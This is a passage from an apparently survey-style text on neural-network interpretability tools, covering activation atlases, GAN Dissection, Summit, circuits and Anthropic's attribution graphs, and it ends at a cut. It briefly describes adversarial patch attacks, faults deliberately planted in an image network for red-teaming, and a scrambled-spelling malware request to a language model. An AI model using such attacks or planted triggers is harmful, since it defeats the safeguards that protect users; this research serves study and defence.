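Real activations never fit this neatly, so the program looks for the closest fit. Because all the numbers are positive, groups can add to each other but not cancel out. Compared with groups without this restriction, they reproduce the activations less efficiently, but in the team's experience they seemed more independent and meaningful.

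The factorization that best fits the activations may leave out a weak channel that strongly affects the label. A user interested in the label can factor the attributions instead. The groups also apply to only one photograph, whereas a researcher can follow a sparse autoencoder's features from image to image.

### Methods without interfaces, and interfaces without methods

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought two research communities had each done half of the work. Machine-learning researchers had developed feature visualization, attribution and ways of compressing activations, but studied them separately and usually presented the results as plain heatmaps. Researchers in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces for neural networks but had not "engaged deeply" with these methods.

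They proposed a grammar of interfaces to help both sides combine their work. Each part of an interface shows content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into units such as neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering select or transform what appears. The table describes four interfaces in these terms.

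| Interface | Units | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Pixels of the input | Attribution to one class | Heatmap |
| ActiVis table | Neurons of a hidden layer | Activations | Shaded circles |
| Semantic dictionary | Neurons of a hidden layer | Activations | Feature visualizations |
| Comparison of two labels | Channels of a hidden layer | Attribution to each class | Feature visualizations, with a heatmap on hovering |

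The ActiVis table and the semantic dictionary differ mainly in the last column. An engineer using ActiVis could see that a column was dark for one class and pale for another, but had to read examples to guess what the neuron detected. This supports the diagnosis, at least for ActiVis. Comparing two labels also resembles Shneiderman's rule, since the user filters channels by their effect on the labels and gets more detail on demand.

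The grammar can describe interfaces that nobody has built yet. For example, if training examples were added as a kind of unit, a user could ask which of them were most responsible for a floppy-ear detector raising the Labrador score.

Hohman and colleagues' survey showed that visualization researchers had read the work on pictures of neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows influence in the other direction. It cites LSTMVis and ActiVis, takes the idea of "information scent" from research on how people search for information, and refers to a data visualization principle about displays that don't mislead. Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces and worked out the grammar with Olah. Visualization research shaped what the article proposed as well as how its diagrams looked, which is better evidence of exchange between the fields than a shared author list.

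The team released their code as a library called Lucid, with notebooks that run in a browser. But they call their interfaces speculative and report no experiment on whether the interfaces help people understand a network better. Subramonyam and Hullman found the same gap in visual analytics.

### From one photograph to a million

Semantic dictionaries explain one photograph at a time. To show what a layer represents across many photographs, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built a map of it in five steps:

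1. They ran a million randomly chosen training images through InceptionV1.
2. From each image, they took the activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gave a million vectors, each with hundreds of entries.
3. A program called UMAP placed the vectors on a plane, with similar vectors near each other.
4. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell.
5. For each cell, they used feature visualization to draw an image that produces activations like the average.

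They also label each cell with the class it supports most, using the same activation-times-gradient method. Cells that contain more vectors can appear larger.

For the last step, Carter and colleagues changed what the program maximizes. The usual target is the dot product of the image's activations h and the desired vector v, which the program can raise by making h longer as well as by pointing it in the right direction. They multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. For v = (1, 0), the usual target gives h = (4, 4) a score of 4 and h = (3, 0) a score of 3. Multiplying once by the cosine changes the scores to about 2.8 and 3, so the vector that points in the right direction scores higher.

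Across an atlas of a middle layer, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. The people have rather uniform skin color, which Carter and colleagues suspect comes from the training data. Comparing atlases of several layers shows how features combine. In a middle layer, sand and water appear separately, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, one picture shows them together.

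In a middle layer of the activation atlas, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, but the surrounding water or buildings help to tell the two classes apart. The atlas gives a more general list of features than Giannandrea's fireboat picture, but it can't show which of them decided the label for a particular photograph.

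### Why a baseball can turn a whale into a shark

Carter and colleagues also made smaller atlases to compare two classes. They kept the activations that contributed strongly to either class and arranged them from left to right by which class they supported more. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. They guessed that the same detector responded to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

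To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the label changed to "baseball".

Two other comparisons suggested similar patches. A round metallic shape supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan". OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* distinguishes the noodles from the other cases, such as the baseball, which works because one detector serves two unrelated purposes. The network had learned that noodles often appear with woks, although they don't make a pan a wok, much as a model might use a feature that correlates with race or sex.

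Carter and colleagues then tested more broadly, using ten patches per comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 of 5 images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about 1 in 2. The second figure counts the best of several attempts, so the first better reflects how a single patch performs. Results varied widely; according to OpenAI, the noodles worked 45 percent of the time, and some patches that exploited a shared detector worked up to 93 percent of the time.

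A patch might also work simply by covering part of the whale. Whales and sharks appear against similar backgrounds, so hiding the whale's head could be enough to make the network classify the image as a shark. Carter and colleagues therefore repeated the test with patches of random noise, which cover the same area without adding a baseball. They plot the results but don't give the rates in the text. Only the amount by which the baseball patch outperforms the noise is evidence for their explanation.

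Even a large difference would leave some doubt, because noise doesn't control for the effect of adding any recognizable object. A photograph of an orange would be a useful second control, since an orange is round and familiar but has no red stitching. Announcing the atlas, Carter (2019) says the baseball "hints at a shortcut" in which the network conflates stitching with an open mouth. The experiment changes only the input, but suppressing the shared activations and pasting the baseball again would show whether the shortcut depends on them.

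Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a picture that merely looks sensible, because the atlas led to a surprising prediction that a test on the network could have disproved. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that they tested only one model, and that patches made by optimization fool networks far more reliably.

They also expected a systematic search to find more patches, and it did. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) reproduced earlier attacks of this kind and found hundreds of new weaknesses without human help. Its program first makes synthetic patches that fool the network, then looks for natural images that produce similar activations. The atlas revealed the weakness before anyone knew to look for it, but it is no longer the best way to find more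 examples.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested how well people can find faults from such pictures. They planted 12 faults in a network, such as labelling any photograph that contains a fork as a cicada. They surveyed 1,000 people, who looked at pictures and chose what triggered each fault from eight options. Pictures of hidden neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong label, and no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The participants had no map to explore and no channels to click on, so this was a test of the pictures alone. The results give some support to the view that pictures of neurons need a good interface, but they don't show that the atlas would have done better.

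### Switching units off in an image generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested hidden units, which in their work are channels, by changing them directly. They studied generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of, for example, a church or a living room. Strobelt, who had led the work on LSTMVis, was a co-author.

They first looked for units that match an object. For each unit, they marked the area where its activation was above a threshold and compared it with the area that a separate model had labelled as, say, "tree". The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If the unit is active on 30 pixels, the tree covers 40 and they share 20, the score is 20 / (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.4. A unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in color, material and angle.

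A match like this only shows correlation. Bau and colleagues therefore forced sets of units on or off and measured the change in the picture:

average effect = E[tree area with units on] − E[tree area with units off]

E is the average over many pictures and positions. Because an object usually depends on several units, they used optimization to find the sets of units with the largest effect.

In a generator of conference room images, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. More than 20 units may also contribute to chairs. Switching off larger sets would help to decide between these explanations.

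When they also switched on 20 door units on a building, a door usually appeared that matched the building's size, angle and style, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed their effect. The label "door unit" is therefore incomplete, since a unit's effect depends on what surrounds it.

The clearest result was that units identified by eye contributed to visible flaws in pictures. In about ten minutes, a person looking at the images that most activated each unit could pick out 20 units associated with such flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of realism, on which lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for pictures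 made with the random units off.

The experiment doesn't validate the pictures of GoogLeNet's neurons, because a generator makes images and a classifier labels them. None of the interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* switches a neuron off. But the experiment shows how a researcher could check the pictures, starting with whether the floppy-ear channel raises the Labrador score.

### Two conditions for trusting the pictures

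Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say their interfaces depend on neurons keeping roughly the same meaning from image to image, on feature visualization showing that meaning accurately, and on sound attribution.

They had some evidence that neurons keep their meaning. For many neurons in GoogLeNet, they had compared varied generated pictures with photographs that activated the neuron to different degrees, and the meanings seemed consistent. They had not used a second model to make the pictures realistic, so the details came from what activated the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in activation space also often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons.

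The same work contains exceptions, including the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars. If a semantic dictionary pairs it with a picture of a cat, the user may see a cat in a photograph of a car. The baseball detector would cause the same confusion. The team suggests that an interface could show several pictures for each neuron or use combinations of neurons with clearer meanings, but the user first has to know that there is a problem. They also chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they didn't know why, so their success with it is weak evidence about other networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can rig a network to produce false pictures.

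The condition on attribution is harder to satisfy when neurons interact. Suppose two channels have activations a = 3 and b = 3, and the class score is max(0, a + b − 4) = 2. If a rises from 0 to 3 first, the score stays at zero until b rises, so b gets all the credit. If the order is reversed, a gets all the credit. Activation times gradient gives each channel 3, and the constant −4 accounts for the difference between their sum and the score. Researchers call attribution path-dependent when it depends on the route the activations take from zero to their final values, and no calculation can determine which route is correct.

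The problem largely disappears between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. In the last layer of the atlas, the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so each activation's contribution is its value times a fixed weight. The labels there are much more trustworthy than those in middle layers, where Carter and colleagues use a linear approximation of all the later layers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues report that, in their experience, attributions to high-level features have been more consistent than attributions to pixels. They doubt that path-dependence dominates the results, but they give no measurements.

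An atlas can only show activations that occur in the sample, although Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 were often enough. Averaging can also create a picture of an activation that no photograph produced. For example, if half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2). A finer grid might separate the two groups, but the right grid size is partly a matter of taste. The atlas also doesn't show how individual neurons combine, and similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers, so it can't serve as a circuit diagram.

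Carter and colleagues tried standard clustering instead of the grid, which guarantees that each average lies close to real activations. They went back to the grid because the clustered pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret, and because a grid lets the user zoom. These are reasonable grounds for an interface design, but they favour legibility over accuracy.

The layout is also unreliable. UMAP compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, and different settings can produce different maps. Newer tools use the same kind of layout. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents labelled maps of a network's neurons, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) maps 32,000 concepts from an image model, with a warning against reading too much into the large-scale arrangement. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with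 Curated Concepts* (2025) pairs a UMAP view with a second kind of map that reveals some of its distortions. A user can reasonably investigate why two neighbouring cells look alike, but shouldn't conclude much from the distance between two regions.

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built atlases for a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue, and four pathologists independently labelled the atlas cells. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.58 for nine types of tissue and 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer, but only 0.11 for eleven specific cancers.

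Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to the difficulty of the categories, since pathologists also disagree more about real images of these cancers. But when the same pathologists labelled the nine tissue types, their agreement fell from 0.75 on real scans to 0.31 on pictures that the program had optimized for those types. The categories were the same in both cases, so most of that drop must come from the pictures.

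## Graphs of connected neurons: Summit, circuits and attribution graphs

An activation atlas shows which features a layer represents, but not how the network builds them from features in the layer before. To study that, researchers draw graphs in which the nodes are internal units, such as channels, and an edge means, roughly, that one unit feeds another. Different graphs define "feeds" differently, so two that look alike can support very different conclusions.

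### One car detector and three kinds of edge

Suppose a unit in an image network detects cars. It multiplies the activations of four units in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. To keep the arithmetic short, each unit has only one activation per photograph. Three photographs of cars, the second with a dog in the back seat, give these invented activations:

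| Earlier unit | Weight | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Wheel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Headlight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fur | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car unit outputs 7, 4 and 7.

In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an edge is the weight between two units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the weight by the earlier unit's activation on one input. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) computes similar products for every image of a class and counts how often each product is among the largest. The program takes the top five, but the top two are enough here.

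| Edge into the car unit | Weight (*Zoom In*) | Activation × weight on photo 2 (*Circuit Tracing*) | Photos in which the product is in the top two (Summit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Wheel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Headlight | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All three definitions give the window and wheel units a positive edge, but they rank the units differently. The headlight unit has the largest weight but contributes nothing to photo 2. The window unit has the smallest positive weight but the highest Summit count, because every photograph shows a window. The fur unit's inhibition appears as a negative number under the first two definitions and disappears under the third.

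Each definition also requires a different test. Someone who knows the weights can predict that changing the headlight weight from 3 to 0 will leave the output for photo 2 at 4 and reduce the output for photo 3 from 7 to 1. Someone who knows the products for photo 2 can predict that switching off the window unit will reduce the output from 4 to 0, and that switching off the fur unit will raise it to 6. A Summit count summarizes what happened across a set of photos, so to predict the effect of switching a unit off, a user must assume that frequent contributors are important.

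### Summit: counting strong links over a class

Hohman, Park and colleagues built Summit at Georgia Tech and presented it at IEEE VIS. They wanted to explain whole classes because users soon tire of comparing explanations of single images. They applied it to InceptionV1 and its 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The program first looks for the most active channels, a step called activation aggregation. For each image i, it takes the highest activation that channel j reaches anywhere in the picture, Z(i, j), and converts it to a share of the layer's total:

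share(i, j) = Z(i, j) / Σₖ Z(i, k)

It then records channels in order, starting with the largest share, until the recorded shares add up to about 3 percent. The result for class c is a count:

A(c, j) = number of images of class c for which the program records channel j

The next step, influence aggregation, finds the links. In a convolutional layer, the input to each channel is a sum of contributions from the channels before it:

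Y(j) = Σᵢ X(i) ∗ K(i, j)

Here X(i) is the grid of activations for the earlier channel i, and K(i, j) is the small grid of weights that connects it to channel j. The star means that the program slides the weights across the activations, multiplying and adding at each position. The influence of i on j is the largest value in the resulting grid:

L(i, j) = max(X(i) ∗ K(i, j))

For every image, the program records the five earlier channels with the greatest influence on each later channel. The weight of the edge from i to j, I(c, i, j), is the number of images of class c for which i is among the five recorded for j.

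The full graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, so Summit extracts a smaller one with Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who moves between channels, choosing heavier edges more often, and who sometimes jumps to a channel with a high activation count. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In the algorithm's standard form, the scores r satisfy

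r = dPr + (1 − d)p

where P holds the edge weights as probabilities, p holds the activation counts after scaling, and d is the chance of following an edge instead of jumping. Summit runs 100 rounds of this calculation. In each layer it keeps the highest-scoring channels until they hold 7.5 percent of the layer's total score.

Hohman, Park and colleagues called the result an **attribution graph**. The interface draws each channel as a feature visualization, with the last layer at the top and thicker lines for heavier edges. It follows Shneiderman's rule closely, since the user starts with a map of all the classes, selects one, filters its graph with a slider, and hovers over a channel to see the ten image patches that activate it most.

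The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its graph contain many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Fish and scale detectors first appear in a middle layer, and they respond only to the fish's body, not to its eyes, face or fins. One unit in that layer seems to detect hands holding fish, and it has strong links from units for scales, people and fish. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding up a tench.

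The Summit paper concludes that the network's prediction depends on the hands-holding-fish unit, but its evidence doesn't establish this. The program counts which channels are active on photographs of tench and never uses the network's score for "tench". Any hand detector will be active on photographs full of hands, whether or not later layers use it to recognize the fish. In the car example, counting the most active unit in each photograph would give the window 2, the headlight 1 and the wheel 0, although the wheel contributed more than the window in photo 1.

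In Summit, Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were strongly active whatever the picture showed, including one that responded to the picture's frame. These channels wrongly appeared important in many classes, so the team excluded them and regenerated all the graphs. A channel that is active on most tench photographs but irrelevant to the label would be much harder to spot.

Hohman and colleagues compared the tench with the lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous. The lionfish graph has detectors for stripes and quills but none for people. This supports the idea that the hands in the tench graph came from the photographs, but the result would be the same if the network detected the hands without using them to identify the tench. The paper does not report a direct test, such as switching off the hands-holding-fish unit and measuring the tench score, or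 showing the network tench that nobody is holding. If the score hardly changed in such a test, the network would not depend on the hands.

An engineer could still use the graph. It helped its users discover that the set of training photographs was unbalanced, and they could confirm this by looking at the photographs, without working out how the network uses hands.

### Circuits: reading a computation from the weights

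*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 and studied the same network. Olah and colleagues proposed spending thousands of hours on single neurons and their connections, as early biologists did on cells, and organized the project around three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
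3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative and compares them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

An edge is a weight, so it does not depend on the input image. Between two channels of a convolutional network, the edge is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the features are directions u and v in neighbouring layers instead of single neurons, the edge is uᵀWv, where W contains all the weights between the layers.

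One of their examples is a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1, which draws on detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The positions of the weights show that windows activate it at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In a simplified version with invented weights, a window adds 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and a wheel adds −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom. An upright car then gives 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the detector outputs zero. One can thus use the weights to predict how the detector will respond to a photograph before the network processes it.

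The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no comparable car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

The evidence for the car detector is a set of pictures showing what each unit responds to and a layout of weights that makes sense given those pictures. If someone has misread the "wheel" unit, the explanation of the weights fails too. Olah and colleagues offer far more evidence for curve detectors, a simpler family of units that each respond to curves at a particular angle.

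Four of their seven arguments concern what activates these units. Images optimized to activate them show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial curves activate a unit only when their orientation is close to the one that unit detects. When someone rotates a photograph, one detector gradually stops firing as the next one in the family starts.

The other three arguments concern connections. A curve detector's strongest positive weights from simpler curve detectors are arranged along a curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later units use curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original.

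This last test is the most demanding, because a researcher with only a vague idea of the mechanism couldn't write down the weights. Even with this test, nobody understands the role of many small weights, and the detectors might occasionally respond to something other than curves. Olah and colleagues admit that the evidence for the third claim is weaker. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, but had not compared whole circuits systematically.

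As a standard of evidence, they also proposed that researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights, so a wrong prediction would refute the researchers' account. They contrasted this standard with user studies and benchmarks, which they thought mostly measure whether a method is useful. Most evaluations in visual analytics measured usefulness too.

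This standard limits how much of a network's behaviour an explanation can cover. A car detector is a tiny part of InceptionV1, and explaining it doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular photograph as a taxi. A weight also shows only what one unit can contribute to another. If no photograph ever activated the headlight unit, its large weight would have no effect.

### Replacing a language model's neurons with features

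Weights are harder to interpret in a language model. Its neurons are often polysemantic, so the weights between them have no simple meaning. Its attention layers also move information between words in amounts that depend on the text, so no fixed weight connects a feature on one word to a feature on another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic deal with the first problem by training a substitute for the neurons. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's. Between them are layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which process each token separately and add their results to its vector. The substitute, a **cross-layer transcoder**, imitates the MLP layers:

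a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, and a(k) lists the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then estimates the output of MLP layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a small fraction of the features are active on any token. But a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, which makes it suitable for tracing a computation.

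Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for a research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest transcoder had 30 million features. When they replaced every MLP layer of the research model with transcoders, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The original had predicted the correct token for all of these test prompts, but with less than 80 percent confidence, so they were harder than average.

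Explaining a substitute model wouldn't be much use if its answer differed from the original model's half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make every layer match the original exactly, and freeze the attention weights at their values on that prompt. The corrected model always gives the original's answer, but the corrections force this agreement, so it isn't evidence that both models use the same mechanism.

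With attention frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the input to later features. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where w adds up all the direct routes from s to t. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold, just as 4 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 4 for the car unit on photo 2. In practice, features seldom account for everything. If they supplied only 3.5 of the 4, a node for the correction terms, called an error node, would supply the other 0.5. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace it further back.

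Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If M is the table of scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

For example, if feature s supplies 0.5 of the input to t, and t supplies 0.4 of the input to the final answer, then s has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the answer through t. The program keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, which reduces their number roughly tenfold. Researchers then group related features by hand.

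Ameisen and colleagues also tried reading the weights between features directly, as Olah and colleagues did between neurons. They found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect on real text. For features active on addition problems, the weights formed a readable pattern, but most others were hard to understand. They still regard units and edges that hold for every input as the goal of circuit research, and say their own graphs fall short of it because each is valid for only one prompt.

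### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

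The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer. Direct edges from Dallas to Austin also form a shortcut.

To check the graph, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

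They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route. Almost any damage might stop a model from saying "Austin", but random damage would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of California. The swap doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two steps and how much from the shortcut. The suppression tests were also harsher than switching a feature off, because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Setting them to zero often changes the answer too little, and the researchers suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

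### How far the checks go

A good result on a single prompt could be luck, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in turn and compared the change in later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The figure is encouraging, but with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are more informative. The researchers also made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

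An addition problem shows how an attribution graph can be broadly right but miss details. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

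Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model computes. The graphs can also fail completely, as with a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

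A graph can also miss the cause of an answer because it includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model invents an answer, the cause may be that these "can't answer" features are inactive, but they won't appear in the graph unless a researcher suspects this and adds them.

In other cases the features are too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand compensates for this but makes the finished diagram partly a matter of judgement.

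Lindsey and colleagues count the interactive viewer among their most important contributions, because the raw graphs are of little use on their own. Researchers can use it to follow paths back from the answer, read the texts that activate each feature, and group features into larger units. The team reports that an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. These times are the team's impression of its own tool, and a controlled study with other users could easily find longer ones.

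In May 2025 Anthropic released code for making attribution graphs from openly available models, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since worked together on replications and extensions.

Summit had used the name "attribution graph" six years earlier, also for an interactive diagram whose nodes show examples when the user hovers over them. But neither of Anthropic's two March 2025 papers mentions Summit in its text. Ameisen and colleagues take the core logic of their graphs from Dunefsky and colleagues, and describe that work and a paper by Ge and colleagues as the most similar to their own. Both papers had already used transcoders to build a graph for each prompt. The shared name is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's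 method comes from Summit.

### Explaining attention

The original attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why information moved from one word to another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model retrieved that word and not another.

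Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. An attention layer contains many **attention heads**, each of which scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one. The score depends on a "query" from the current token and a "key" from the earlier one. If the researchers write both tokens' vectors as combinations of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

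score = Σᵢ Σⱼ q(i) × k(j) × m(i, j) + remaining terms

Here q(i) is the activation of feature i on the current token, k(j) is the activation of feature j on the earlier token, and m(i, j) is the head's weight for that pair. The remaining terms cover constants and anything the features don't reconstruct.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first use the word before "Sally" to mark it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names, especially names of aunts and uncles, so they find "Sally" and copy it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the relevant heads read their keys. The model then suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

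The addition changed the meaning of an edge again. To work out which head carries each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. Edges that pass through MLP layers are then no longer linear. They are gradient-based estimates, so they may hold only for very small changes to the prompt's activations.

A label such as "finds names of aunts" also describes what a head does on one prompt, and it may do something else in other texts. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), presents an interactive tool that shows a head's behaviour across a large, varied collection of text. The user picks a head from a scatter plot, looks at the passages where it is most active and the tokens it most often connects, and can then break any score down into pairs of features. One head previously studied for measuring line length turned out also to join the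 two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. According to Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, the tool became available on Neuronpedia in June 2026 for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

In one case study, the tokens that a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connected were mostly places, with some people and teams, but the passages didn't reveal a rule, so Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to the footballer Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. They guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

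The pattern was less clear in real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The breakdown into features showed that a feature for Zambia was active on that "a". An earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature to the "a", where the later head read it. Nobody could have found this edge between the two attention heads from the words alone.

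The researchers checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other countries. With "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as they expected for a country that does belong. With 51 other African countries that, like Ivory Coast, don't belong, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original attention. Many of the head's other passages didn't clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does.

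## When a clear picture is wrong

Summit's graphs and Anthropic's attribution graphs both depend on labels for their nodes. Someone looks at the examples that activate a unit most strongly, sees fish scales or names of aunts, and writes that down. The label depends on three steps of reasoning:

1. The unit's strongest examples share a pattern.
2. The unit detects that pattern.
3. The network uses the unit for that purpose.

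Each step can fail even when the picture is clear. People see patterns in unrelated examples. A real pattern can come from the collection of examples the researcher searched rather than from the unit. The network may not use what the unit detects, or may use it for something the examples don't suggest.

### A neuron with three meanings

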